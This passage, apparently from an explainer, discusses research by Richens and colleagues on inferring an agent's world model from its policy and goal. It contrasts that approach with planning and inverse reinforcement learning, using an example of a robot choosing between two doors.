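It also shows nothing about the agent's goal, because that goal comes from its instructions. The same agent, with the same world model, would go to G, avoid G or collect every key if told to. An aligned agent and a misaligned one could therefore have identical world models.

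Richens and colleagues infer an agent's world model from its policy and goal. They compare this with two older problems. Planning works out a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. Each method needs two of the three, but someone trying to explain a wrong move often has only the policy. An owner who wrongly assumes that the robot at the two doors wants parcel A will conclude that it has mixed up the doors.
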